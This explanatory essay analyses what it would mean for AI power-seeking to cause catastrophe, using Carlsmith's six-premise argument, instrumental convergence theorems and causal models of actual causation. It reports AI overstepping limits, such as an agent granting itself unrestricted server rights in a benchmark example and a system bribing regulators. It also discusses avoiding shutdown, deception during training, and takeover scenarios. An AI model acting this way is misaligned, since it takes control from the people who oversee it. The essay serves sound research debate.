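# What it would mean for power-seeking to be the cause of AI catastrophe

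## What does it mean to say that power-seeking will cause an AI catastrophe?

Many people who worry about advanced artificial intelligence fear that developers will build systems that can make and carry out long plans, and that some of these systems will have goals nobody intended. Such systems would seek power, because power helps with almost any goal, and eventually humans could no longer stop them. In this debate, *power-seeking* means an AI system's acting to gain or keep control over resources, people or its own continued operation. An *AI catastrophe* is an event or process that comes about through AI and kills a large part of humanity or permanently removes humanity's control over its future. The claim that power-seeking will cause an AI catastrophe means that if one happens, AI systems seeking power will be its main cause.

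Some versions of the claim are stronger than others. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, makes the case in five steps: people will likely build advanced AI systems with long-term goals; such systems may be inclined to seek power and disempower humanity; they could succeed; people might build them without enough safeguards anyway; and work on the problem is neglected but tractable. Victoria Krakovna, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind speaking for herself, is more direct. In AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, she puts the chance that AI causes extinction over the next 15 years at around 10%, and her main account of how things would go wrong is misaligned power-seeking. An AI system is *misaligned* if it has goals, or acts on goals, that its developers and users did not intend.

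Philosophers call the argument the Problem of Power-Seeking. Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini survey it under that name in *Artificial Intelligence*, setting aside human error and malicious misuse without suggesting that those risks are smaller. They report little consensus on how likely a catastrophe is. The steps in the list from 80,000 Hours are hedged with "may", "could" and "might", so someone could accept all of them and still think that most AI catastrophes would start some other way.

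### The six-premise argument

The best-known detailed version is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and execute plans in pursuit of objectives. And they understand reasonably well what gaining and keeping power would let them do. Carlsmith estimated the probability that each premise would hold by 2070, assuming the earlier premises hold.

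| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and with high impact, doing, say, over $1 trillion of damage between them | 65% | 13.5% |
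| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, a drastic loss in the value of the futures open to humanity | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's estimate in April 2021 was about 5%. He called it unstable, since trying low and high values for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. His later essay *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* gives a "double-digit" probability that the technology destroys the future of the human species, but that figure covers advanced AI in general, so it isn't a second revision of the original estimate. The 65% in the top row is probably the most outdated input, since it was a forecast of whether the machines would exist at all. Replacing it with 100% and leaving the other rows unchanged raises the product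 to about 8%.

The third and fourth premises rely on *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that some means, such as power, are useful for a wide range of final goals and that many agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that an agent may not pursue something just because it would be useful. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and the welfare of others. For the argument to succeed, AI systems must not only find power useful but also pursue it far enough to disempower humanity. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds at least some truth in the thesis but thinks it may be of limited use for prediction.

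The last column of the table also distinguishes two meanings of "power-seeking will cause a catastrophe". One is that power-seeking, once it happens on a large scale, leads to catastrophe. In 2021 Carlsmith thought this less likely than not. He put the chance of the last two premises, given the first four, at 38% (40% times 95%). The other meaning is that catastrophes, when they happen, come from power-seeking. The six premises give no information about this, because they describe no other kind of catastrophe. Carlsmith introduced the argument as one version of the worry and added that "it's not the only version". His total leaves out scenarios in which AI gives power to the wrong people and those in which misalignment leads to catastrophe without any power-seeking.

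### Other routes

*Clarifying AI X-risk*, a 2022 literature review by members of DeepMind's safety team, sorts published threat models by the technical cause of the trouble and by the path from there to catastrophe. The two technical causes are *specification gaming*, in which developers reward the wrong behavior during training, and *goal misgeneralization*, in which the system stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. The two paths are misaligned power-seeking and interaction among multiple systems that humans depend on and cannot easily stop. Five threat models, those of Carlsmith, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah, combine both technical causes with misaligned power-seeking.

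The full list, in the companion *Threat Model Literature Review*, has ten entries. Three more reach catastrophe through power-seeking from a single technical cause, which makes eight out of ten on that path and two on the other. These are counts of writings, so they don't show that power-seeking accounts for 80% of the risk. The reviewers chose popular writings in which the main source of risk is technical, which excluded stories about people misusing AI. When the team then looked for a threat model its members could agree on, it asked which was most likely given an existential catastrophe *from misaligned AI*, which leaves out a good part of what could go wrong with AI.

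Sorting the entries within the list also took some judgment. The reviewers classified one of Christiano's two failure stories as not involving power-seeking, although his later comments suggest that he imagined it in both. They analyzed a version without it partly because that version differed most from the other entries. Had they followed his comments, the count might have been nine entries with power-seeking and one without.

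At least four things other than power-seeking by AI could cause an AI catastrophe. People could misuse AI. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei 2026), an essay by the head of the AI company Anthropic, lists biological and cyber attacks by small actors and totalitarian control by large ones alongside the danger from AI's own goals. Humans could gradually lose influence, as in the Christiano story just mentioned, where AI systems get better and better at whatever is easy to measure until human values no longer shape where society goes. AI systems could behave erratically, without any stable goal, and wreck something that billions of people depend on. Or the harm could come from many systems interacting. In a story by Andrew Critch, automated companies compete to produce and trade until they have used up the farmland, water and oxygen that humans need, and the outcome hardly depends on which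 companies take part.

### "Power-seeking", "cause" and "mainly"

Whether power-seeking is a better explanation than these rivals depends on what the term covers. *Power-seeking* can mean anything from an AI system grabbing some extra running time to a bid for permanent control of the world, and it can include what people do as well. Ngo's talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models* uses the category "misaligned coalition" for groups of humans and AIs that try to grab power illegitimately. If a general stages a coup with the help of obedient AI, that is power-seeking in Ngo's wide sense, but it is misuse if only the AI's own goals count.

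It is harder to say what *cause* means. The six-premise argument multiplies the probabilities of its premises, so the product is zero if any one of them is zero. That is true of the fourth premise, that the systems seek power, and equally of the second, that there are incentives to build them. The multiplication therefore gives no more reason to call power-seeking the cause of the catastrophe than to call commercial incentives the cause. Carlsmith has a separate reason for putting power-seeking at the center. He observes that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but is not trying to spread, whereas a power-seeking AI system would work against the people trying to contain it. This may well be a good reason, and a person who says "power-seeking is the cause" is relying on it or on something like it, since the multiplication alone doesn't support the claim.

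The word *mainly* could mean that power-seeking is the largest single route to catastrophe or that it accounts for most of the risk. If power-seeking carried 40% of the total risk and two other routes carried 30% each, only the first would be true. Some people may instead mean that power-seeking matters more than the other factors within each catastrophe. An absolute figure, such as a 5% risk of catastrophe from power-seeking, isn't enough to show which of these claims is true. If all the other routes together came to 1%, power-seeking would account for most of the risk, but if they came to 20%, it would be a minor part.

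### A match and some dry leaves

Philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists have tools for sorting out claims like these, and a small fire is enough to introduce them. A walker drops a match on dry leaves and a wood burns down. Let M be 1 if someone drops a match and 0 if not, let L be 1 if the leaves are dry, and let F be 1 if there is a fire. In the simplest case

F = M × L,

so there is a fire only when there is both a match and dry leaves. A *causal model* is a set of variables with equations of this sort, which specify how each variable depends on the others.

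An *intervention* sets one variable to a value from outside the model and leaves the other equations as they are. If we set M to 0, F becomes 0, whatever the leaves are like. Observing that M is 0 is different, because the observation can also be evidence about other variables. Suppose walkers come out only in dry weather. If a ranger finds that nobody dropped a match today, she has some evidence that the day was wet, and so that the wood was safe anyway. If she instead confiscates everyone's matches at the gate, she prevents the fire but learns nothing about the weather. Similarly, if the AI systems that never sought power had also done no great harm, that might only be because they were too weak to do any. It would not follow that removing the tendency to seek power from a strong system would make it safe.

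The match and the dry leaves play the same role in the equation, since intervening on either one prevents the fire. But most people would call the match the cause and the leaves a condition. Philosophers and psychologists call this *causal selection*. Which factor people select can depend on the question. Suppose walkers dropped matches in two woods and only one burned. If someone asks why this wood burned rather than the other, the answer is its dry leaves. The other wood is the *contrast*, the alternative against which an event is explained.

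Causal claims can also be *singular* or *general*. "This match caused Tuesday's fire" is a singular claim about one event, while "dropped matches cause forest fires" is a general claim about what tends to happen. The general claim can be true even though most dropped matches go out harmlessly. It's also possible for a singular claim to be true when the cause is so odd that no general claim about it is worth making. No AI catastrophe has happened yet, so for now any claim about what causes them must either be general or say what would be true of each possible catastrophe if it happened.

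The same kind of model can be built for the AI case with four variables, each true or false. Call it the running example. P is true if an AI system seeks power. W is true if the safeguards against it are weak. D stands for every other route to catastrophe, rolled into one. E is the catastrophe, and

E = (P and W) or D.

A catastrophe occurs if an AI system seeks power (P) while safeguards are weak (W), or if another route occurs (D). It can therefore come about in three ways: through the power-seeking route alone, through the other route alone, or through both. In this example, P has probability 0.1, W has 0.8 and D has 0.02, and the three are independent, so learning about one gives no information about the others. These numbers are chosen to make the arithmetic easy and are not estimates. The power-seeking route then has a probability of 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08.

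| What happens | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Only the power-seeking route | 0.08 × 0.98 | 0.0784 |
| Only the other route | 0.92 × 0.02 | 0.0184 |
| Both routes | 0.08 × 0.02 | 0.0016 |
| Catastrophe in total | | 0.0984 |

The second row includes a probability of 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.0004 that an AI system seeks power, good safeguards stop it, and the catastrophe happens by the other route. In that case, the power-seeking does no harm. The model needs W to allow for such cases because, as Carlsmith stresses, getting from seeking power to having it is far from automatic.

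The least realistic assumption is that W and P are independent. Carlsmith's 2024 essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* lists the AI's own estimate of its chance of success among the factors that determine whether a rational system would attempt a takeover. If that is right, weak safeguards would make power-seeking more likely as well as more dangerous, and a better model would have an arrow from W to P. Carlsmith also finds that the classic arguments for AI risk depend heavily on the assumption that takeover would be very easy by many different paths, which in the running example amounts to setting W close to 1. The simple version is still good enough to show where the readings of the claim differ.

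### Five versions of the claim

With this vocabulary, "an AI catastrophe would come mainly from power-seeking" can mean at least five things:

- The involvement claim: power-seeking by AI would be among the causes of most AI catastrophes.
- The dependence claim: most AI catastrophes would not have happened had the AI not sought power.
- The selection claim: power-seeking deserves to be singled out as the cause, with the other factors treated as conditions.
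- The contrastive claim: power-seeking explains why there was a catastrophe rather than some stated alternative.
- The share claim: removing power-seeking by AI would remove more than half of the total probability of AI catastrophe.

In the first two claims, "most" means more than half of the total probability of catastrophe, which is 0.0984 in the running example. Both claims rest on singular claims about particular catastrophes. To check them, we go through each way the catastrophe could happen, ask whether power-seeking was a cause of it or whether it would have happened anyway, and add up the probabilities. To check the share claim, we start from an intervention on P and don't need to judge any particular catastrophe. The selection and contrastive claims depend on the equations, but also on what people regard as normal and which alternative they have in mind.

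## What counts as power-seeking, and whose?

Suppose a company puts an AI agent in charge of a Linux server and asks it to create a user called "auditor" who can read the system logs but change nothing. The agent creates the user, then edits a file so that the agent itself can run any command on the machine without entering a password. Nobody asked for this, and the task didn't require it. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) gives this as an example of what its benchmark is meant to detect. Whether this is power-seeking depends on which of four things the term refers to.

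### One action in four senses

If power-seeking is defined as *behavior*, the edit counts whatever the reason behind it. Azarm and colleagues define it this way, as attempts to acquire resources, evade oversight or resist termination beyond what the assigned task requires. They ran seven frontier models through 2,800 tasks in total. After checking their automated judges against human annotators, they estimated rates between 0 and about 5%, depending on the model. When they explicitly prompted models to seek power, the judges detected it every time, so the low rates probably don't come from an insensitive test.

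As a *lasting disposition*, power-seeking is a tendency to do this sort of thing across many situations. A single edit doesn't establish one, since the agent may have misread the instruction. Dispositions can also change during training. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, gave the same 76 test items to 16 versions of one small language model, saved at successive points in its training. They counted answers whose reasoning favored things like deception or evading shutdown. The share was 25% after the first stage of fine-tuning, 46% at its peak early in reinforcement learning, and 12% at the end. Their two automated judges agreed on only 55% of the items at the peak, so the exact figure there is doubtful. They also warn that such an answer doesn't show that the model has a matching goal or that the behavior would carry over to other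 contexts.

The other two senses concern motive. If the agent wants unrestricted rights because it sees eight more tasks waiting and expects to finish them faster that way, it seeks power as a *means to another goal*. If it would want the rights even with no tasks left, it seeks power as a *goal in itself*. An engineer could tell the two apart by offering the agent a quicker way to finish the tasks that requires giving up the rights. An agent that wanted the rights only as a means should accept.

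Some tests measure none of these directly. In *Cortex* (2026), an automated judge reads a model's answer to a question and gives it the top score if it clearly expresses a willingness or desire to gain, keep or use power. A model could get that score without opening any file it shouldn't, and the agent on the server could get the lowest score by saying it has no interest in power.

Instrumental convergence is a thesis about power as a means to other goals. But a catastrophe requires only power-seeking behavior, whatever the motive, since humans would lose control just as completely to a system that wanted power to meet a production target as to one that wanted it for its own sake. The variable P in the running example therefore stands for power-seeking behavior on a scale large enough to bring about a catastrophe if safeguards are weak, so gaining extra rights on one server doesn't make P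 true.

### Power as average achievable value

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) give the best-known formal definition of power in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They treat power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by how well an agent could do on average across possible goals.

Their agent moves among a finite number of states, and each state carries a reward. A *reward function* R assigns a number to every state and represents a goal. The *discount rate* γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count, and an agent with γ close to 1 is far-sighted. V\*(s, γ) is the largest total of discounted rewards that the agent could collect starting from state s. The power of that state is

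POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where E is the average over all the reward functions the agent might have, weighted by their probabilities. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because the agent has no control over where it already is. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

In their example, an agent can enter a room on the left, a room on the right, or a shutdown state, and it can never come back. Each room has two spots beyond the doorway. The agent can stay on either spot in the right-hand room, but on only one in the left-hand room, where it must keep walking back and forth to collect the reward on the other. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1.

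| Where the agent is | What it can do | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Remain there | 1/2 |
| Left room, on the spot where it can stay | Stay, or alternate between the two spots | About 0.58 if far-sighted |
| Right room, on either spot | Settle on the better of the two spots | 2/3 |

One half is the average of a single random draw, and two thirds is the average of the higher of two draws. The left room's value is between these because the agent gets the second reward only every other step.

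An action *seeks power*, compared with another, if it leads on average to states with more power. The theorems concern what is true for "most" reward functions. A claim holds for most reward functions in this sense if, whichever reward function we start from, at least as many ways of shuffling its rewards among the states favor the claim as go against it. Turner and colleagues prove that if one state offers all the options of another, after a relabeling of states, it has more power in this sense. Under some further conditions on the layout, the action that leads to more options is also the best action for most reward functions.

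They prove a separate result for agents that care only about their average reward in the long run. These agents tend to go to whichever part of the environment offers more places to end up. Shutdown is a single place with no exit, so avoiding it is best under most reward functions. In the two-room example with independent random rewards, shutdown is the best place to end up less than a quarter of the time, because its reward has to beat the rewards of three other spots where the agent could stay.

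The best action does not always lead to more power. If it did, the theorems would be empty. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one path leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, but with random rewards the second path is the best one two times out of three. The more powerful state gives access to three final states, but two of them are quicker to reach by the other path, so gaining power can mean taking a longer route.

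The theorems cover agents that act optimally in finite environments they can fully observe, but Turner and colleagues note that learned behavior is rarely optimal. The link to catastrophe is a conjecture. They extrapolate from their results and expect far-sighted optimal agents to accumulate resources to the detriment of any other agents in the environment. They add that nobody yet understands formally when or why seeking power in their sense disempowers others.

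### From useful to catastrophic

The gap between such results and a takeover of the world is the subject of Thorstad's paper, which separates three claims:

- Goal Realization: some things, such as power, would make an agent more likely to achieve its goals, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

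Nick Bostrom's influential 2012 statement of instrumental convergence joined the first two claims with the word "implying". Gallow rejects that inference in *Instrumental Divergence*. He says being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take to get it. Similarly, if an AI system's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources first would make you wait longer. Even Goal Realization needs some care, since Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that such arguments depend on an account of what it is to "promote" a goal.

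The step from the second claim to the third is larger. Thorstad's example of modest power-seeking is hoping to be paid every month, since money is a form of power. Very few people want to rule the world, partly because most of them find the idea unappealing. Misalignment alone would not make AI systems differ from us here, since a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned but harmless. Thorstad thinks the argument needs systems that give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or that value something so much that it outweighs everything else.

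He doubts that training will produce such systems, partly because language models have a good grasp of morality. He told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect all living humans with tumors to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is rather weak evidence because, like the *Cortex* rubric, it tests what a model says in conversation, and a system can understand why an action is wrong without being motivated to avoid it.

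### Three objections to the theorems

Thorstad's case against the theorems doesn't depend on that exchange. His first objection is *premise shifting*. Turner and colleagues most directly establish that agents tend to keep their options open and avoid shutdown. That would help explain why people couldn't switch off an AI system that was already trying to disempower them, but it doesn't show that the system would try. And if power is just being in a good position to achieve one's goals, an agent could seek it to benefit humanity or save the whales. Whether seeking it hurts anyone depends on the agent's goals, which the theorems don't specify.

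The second objection concerns *threat durability*. A threat matters less if engineers can easily remove it, and Thorstad describes a fix that follows from the theorems themselves. Engineers would replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave. Inside, the agent can move between any two states, but all that happens is some harmless internal process like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of each room, so by the same reasoning most reward functions make it best to go in. A defender can accept this, in which case the danger has an easy solution, or reply that a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are much alike and treat them as one. But then counting states is no longer a good guide to how agents will behave, which undermines the result about shutdown, since that result came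 from counting states.

A defender could escape this dilemma by counting only states that differ in some way the agent cares about. Dreamland would then shrink to a single state while the rooms stayed large, provided the agent cares about what is in the rooms. But this requires an assumption about what agents want, and much of the theorems' appeal was that they seemed to need few such assumptions.

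The third objection is that permuted goals are *motivationally inert*. An agent acts on the values it has, and shuffled versions of them matter only if it could easily have ended up with one. Suppose an agent values shutdown at 3, the spots in the left room at 2, the spots in the right room at 1 and everything else at 0. It will shut itself down. If we swap the 3 with one of the 1s, it will go right, and if we swap the 3 with the value of the left-hand spot where it can stay, it will go left. Most shuffles produce an agent that avoids shutdown, but that doesn't change what the original agent will do. Similarly, Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers would produce a robber, but that doesn't show that Thorstad could easily have become one.

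This seems to me the most serious of the three objections.

Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection, noting that some shuffles may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. How training shapes an AI system's goals remains in dispute, and the theorems don't cover it.

### What Tarsney defends and concedes

Tarsney (2025) responds to earlier criticism of this kind. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) makes five objections to the theorems. One is that they treat AI systems as wise enough to overpower humanity but too foolish to respond to the reasons against doing so. Tarsney starts again with fewer assumptions about the agent's goals and surroundings instead of repairing the theorems.

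The agent faces a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of several outcomes. Its power at any point is the range of probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about from there. Tarsney imagines a *random agent*, which maximizes expected utility and gets its goals from a random process that favors no outcome over another. The strength of the result depends on which of four meanings of "range" we choose.

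| One position gives more power than another if | Offered the two, a random agent |
|---|---|
| it allows everything the other allows, and more | is more likely to choose it than the other |
| it extends what the other allows in every direction | chooses it with probability 1 |
| the first condition holds after relabeling the outcomes | is at least as likely to choose it as the other |
| the second condition holds after relabeling the outcomes | is more likely to choose it than the other |

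The top two rows don't rely on relabeling, which helps with Dreamland. Tarsney argues that, with a little idealization, a living agent can do nothing and so bring about whatever would have happened had it died. Survival therefore allows everything that death allows, and usually more. The same argument applies to Dreamland if an agent outside it could count sheep just as well. Gallow, who also assumes random desires, finds no general bias toward survival or acquiring resources, but he does find biases toward leaving less to chance, keeping one's present desires and having more choices later. The disagreement over survival seems to depend on whether an agent has to give anything up to stay alive. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) contest even the bias toward keeping one's desires, arguing in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent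 to preserve its goals.

Tarsney also proves that no ranking of all possible positions by power can predict what random agents will tend to choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving the other nine at 1/12 each. An agent that hates one outcome and is happy with the other nine prefers the first position, because it is then sure to be happy, while in the second its chance of being happy is 11/12. An agent that wants one outcome and is indifferent among the rest prefers the second, because its chance of getting that outcome is 1/4 instead of 1/9. Neither position is simply the more powerful one, and we can't predict the choice without knowing something about the agent's goals.

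The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An expected-utility maximizer could do no better than to have it, and would find nearly absolute power nearly as attractive. So instrumental convergence is more useful for predicting the behavior of AI systems that have a good chance of taking over than of systems in a world like ours, where even the most powerful have rivals and pursuing power is risky. The first kind of system is the one that matters for a claim about catastrophe. Tarsney remarks that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would tend to seek power would be more than enough reason to worry.

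Tarsney makes substantial concessions, though. He doesn't argue that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random, so the third objection stands. Those systems might have values that make them disinclined to seek power, or an aversion to the act of seizing it. One agent's power also doesn't always reduce another's. If several friends order a pizza and each would go along with whatever topping another suggested, each has absolute power over the pizza. Tarsney expects power to become at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer to each other. His argument defends Goal Pursuit when an agent's goals are unknown and gives a reason to think the pull toward power is strongest where success is likely, but it doesn't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

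### When the claim becomes true by definition

Broad definitions of power make Goal Realization easy to prove. If power is the ability to pursue your ends effectively and without giving anything up, it is obviously useful. Gallow points out that birthday candles are useful in the same sense if having them requires giving nothing up, but nobody concludes that superintelligent robots will wield them. Tarsney replies that simple results can still be informative. A random agent will sometimes accept a risk of a bad outcome to reach a more powerful position, and the results also cover more specific aims, such as gathering information.

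That is a fair defense of instrumental convergence, but it doesn't help someone who uses the broad sense in a claim about causes. In the running example, the power-seeking route accounts for 0.08 of the 0.0984 total probability of catastrophe, or about 81%. If "power-seeking" covers anything an AI system does to put itself in a better position to achieve its goals, then an AI system that looks things up before helping a terrorist design a virus is seeking power. So are the automated companies that use up the farmland and water. Much of D then counts as power-seeking, and the share rises from 81% toward 100%, although no catastrophe has become more or less likely.

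The broad sense also makes P true in nearly all cases where nothing terrible happens, because harmless AI systems look things up too. Setting P to 0 would require removing every capable, goal-directed AI system, so the dependence claim would mean little more than that most AI catastrophes wouldn't happen without capable AI. Hardly anyone would deny that, and it gives no reason to worry about power-seeking in particular.

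A useful definition of power-seeking has to exclude some of what capable systems do. Azarm and colleagues exclude whatever the task requires. This works well for a server administrator, although they admit that it can be unclear what a task requires, and their automated judges tended at first to flag too much. Carlsmith's fourth premise excludes power-seeking that is intended or has little impact. Another option is to count only control gained at other people's expense, which would exclude the friends with the pizza. These definitions classify some cases differently, especially when the task is itself to seize power.

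### People who seek power through AI

When a general stages a coup with the help of obedient AI, the AI doesn't go beyond its task. Its actions therefore aren't power-seeking by the definition in *SysAdmin*, even though they help the general take control of the country.

People usually sort such cases by who wanted the bad outcome. Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, sets out the standard categories. In misuse, the people involved wanted the outcome. In misalignment, the AI wanted it and its creators didn't. In an accident, it happened through error, although those in power didn't want it. Grace finds these categories less helpful for specific scenarios. In one that she considers likely, AI gives some people what they want at the expense of distant or future resources that they don't own or care about. Neither these people nor the AI need have wanted the harm.

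Richard Ngo goes further in *Reframing AGI Threat Models* and proposes dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. Once AI systems are agents, misusing one mostly means telling it to act on its own, and what follows may look much the same as if the AI had decided to act unprompted. Many of the precautions also overlap. For example, finding hidden triggers that someone has planted in a model is technically much like finding a model that behaves well until it has an opportunity to misbehave. Ngo therefore uses the category of a misaligned coalition, which covers both people and AIs. He thinks we usually don't need to know who is in charge inside the coalition, and perhaps nobody in it knows.

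This may well be right for someone designing defenses, but for a claim about causes it matters who chose to seek power, because the answer changes which interventions would have prevented the result. Suppose that a company, unlike the general, only tells an AI system to raise profits, and then finds that the system has bribed the regulators. The company supplied the goal, but the AI chose power as the means, and another system with the same instructions might have cut costs instead. Training AI systems not to seek power on their own initiative could prevent the bribes. It wouldn't stop the general, because that would take an AI system or an army that refuses such orders. So it makes sense to count the company's case as power-seeking by AI and the general's as power-seeking by a person, which belongs in D. The distinction is less clear if the AI persuaded the general to seek power.

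Whose power-seeking we count affects the figures. Suppose half of the probability of D comes from people who use AI to seize power, and that this never coincides with the other half. If only power-seeking by AI counts, its route accounts for about 81% of the total probability of catastrophe, as before. If power-seeking by any member of a misaligned coalition counts, the figure rises to about 91%. The extra ten percentage points come entirely from the goals of people, so someone who defends the claim with the second figure has shown less about the goals of AI systems than it may seem.

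## Would the catastrophe have happened without power-seeking?

Suppose an AI system that runs a company's supply chain gains control of ports, then power grids, then governments, and humanity never regains control. One way to tell whether the system's power-seeking caused this is to ask what would have happened without it. If humanity would have kept control, the power-seeking was a cause. Lawyers call this the *but-for test*, because an act counts as a cause if the harm would not have happened but for that act.

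David Lewis built a theory of causation on this idea in 1973. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains, one event *counterfactually depends* on another in Lewis's sense if both happened and the first would not have happened without the second. The two events have to be distinct. You can't say "hello" loudly without saying "hello", but saying it doesn't cause you to say it loudly. Similarly, if we defined an AI catastrophe as an AI system's successful bid for permanent power, no catastrophe could happen without power-seeking, but only because of how we defined it.

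The dependence claim applies the but-for test to each way a catastrophe could happen. In the running example, where E = (P and W) or D, a catastrophe depends on power-seeking when the power-seeking route (P and W) occurs without D. Such cases account for about 80% of the total probability, so the dependence claim is true in the example.

### Suzy, Billy and the bottle

Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, and Billy's flies through the place where the bottle had been. Nearly everyone agrees that Suzy's throw caused the bottle to shatter. Yet her throw fails the but-for test, because without it Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later. Philosophers call this *preemption*.

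Lewis could explain some cases of preemption with chains of dependence. Two assassins take aim at a dictator, and the second holds fire after seeing the first pull the trigger. The death doesn't depend on the first assassin's taking aim, since the second would have fired otherwise. But the bullet in mid-air depends on the first assassin's taking aim, and the death depends on the bullet, because by then the second assassin has given up. Lewis counted the first event in such a chain as a cause of the last. This doesn't work for Suzy, because Billy never gives up. Even when her rock is in mid-air, the bottle will shatter with or without it.

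We could insist that the bottle would have shattered at a slightly different time, and that this would have been a different event. Lewis rejected this as a general policy. If someone eats dinner and then drinks poison, the full stomach makes the death slower, but we wouldn't normally call dinner a cause of death.

The but-for test also fails in cases of *overdetermination*, such as when both rocks hit the bottle at the same instant and either would have been enough to break it. Neither throw passes the test, although it would be odd to say that neither had anything to do with the bottle breaking. Lewis thought that people had no clear judgments about these cases and that the cases were a poor test for a theory.

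### Freezing part of what happened

The most influential approach to both problems uses causal models. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2008) defines *actual causation*, or what caused a particular event, by whether the effect depends on the cause under suitable conditions. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) gives a simpler version. Roughly, X caused E if both happened and we can hold some of the other variables at their actual values so that changing X would have prevented E.

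For the bottle, Halpern uses separate variables for throwing and hitting:

Suzy hits = Suzy throws

Billy hits = Billy throws and Suzy does not hit

Bottle shatters = Suzy hits or Billy hits

Billy's rock didn't actually hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw isn't a cause, because the bottle shatters without it no matter which other facts we hold fixed.

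When both rocks hit at once, the two versions of the definition give different answers. Under Halpern and Pearl's version, we can suppose that Billy didn't throw, although he did. Suzy's throw then makes a difference, so it is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is Billy's. Under Halpern's version, we can hold other events fixed only as they actually happened, so neither throw is a cause on its own. The two throws together are a cause, and each is part of it. Halpern adds that what we ordinarily call causes often correspond to such parts.

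The verdict also depends on which variables the model includes. If it includes only the two throws and the bottle, Suzy and Billy play exactly the same role, so the model gives no basis for calling her throw the cause rather than his. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, conclude that a model of preemption needs a variable whose value depends on which event was the real cause, such as the side from which the bullet entered the body in a murder trial. They suggest adding variables until the verdict stops changing. Halpern and Pearl think people who disagree about a cause should have to argue about which model is better.

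No definition of actual causation has won general acceptance. Holger Andreas and Mario Günther alone have proposed seven. In *Difference-Making without Making a Difference*, Beckers (2026) proves that the latest of these, which they present as an alternative to counterfactual accounts, is equivalent to a counterfactual one. For the claims about AI, the choice of definition matters less than whether there was already another way for the catastrophe to happen.

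### A second route behind the takeover

While the supply-chain system is taking over, people may already be voluntarily handing control to other AI systems. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how this could happen without any coordinated power-seeking by AI. Companies replace people with AI because it is profitable, then use their growing wealth to push governments and culture toward accepting more automation. In a similar scenario in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), people lose their jobs to AI and eventually can't afford basic necessities.

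Let R be true if such a process is under way and would end in catastrophe unless a takeover came first. T is a successful takeover, and G is the gradual route running to completion. The equations have the same form as those for the bottle:

T = P and W

G = R and not T

E = T or G

Suppose P, W and R are all true. Then the takeover happens and the gradual route never finishes, so G is false. Without power-seeking, G would have been true and the catastrophe would have happened anyway, so it didn't depend on power-seeking. But if we hold G false, as it actually was, removing P prevents the catastrophe. Power-seeking was therefore a cause, and the gradual process that people had started was only a backup.

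If most catastrophes were like this, the involvement claim would be true and the dependence claim false. Suppose takeovers still have a probability of 0.08, but in 90% of them the gradual route would have led to catastrophe anyway. This could be because a society that has already handed its banks and armies to AI systems is easy to take over. Without a takeover, the gradual route has a probability of 0.02, as D did before. The total probability of catastrophe is still 0.0984. Power-seeking is among the causes of 81% of catastrophes, but only 8% of catastrophes depend on it.

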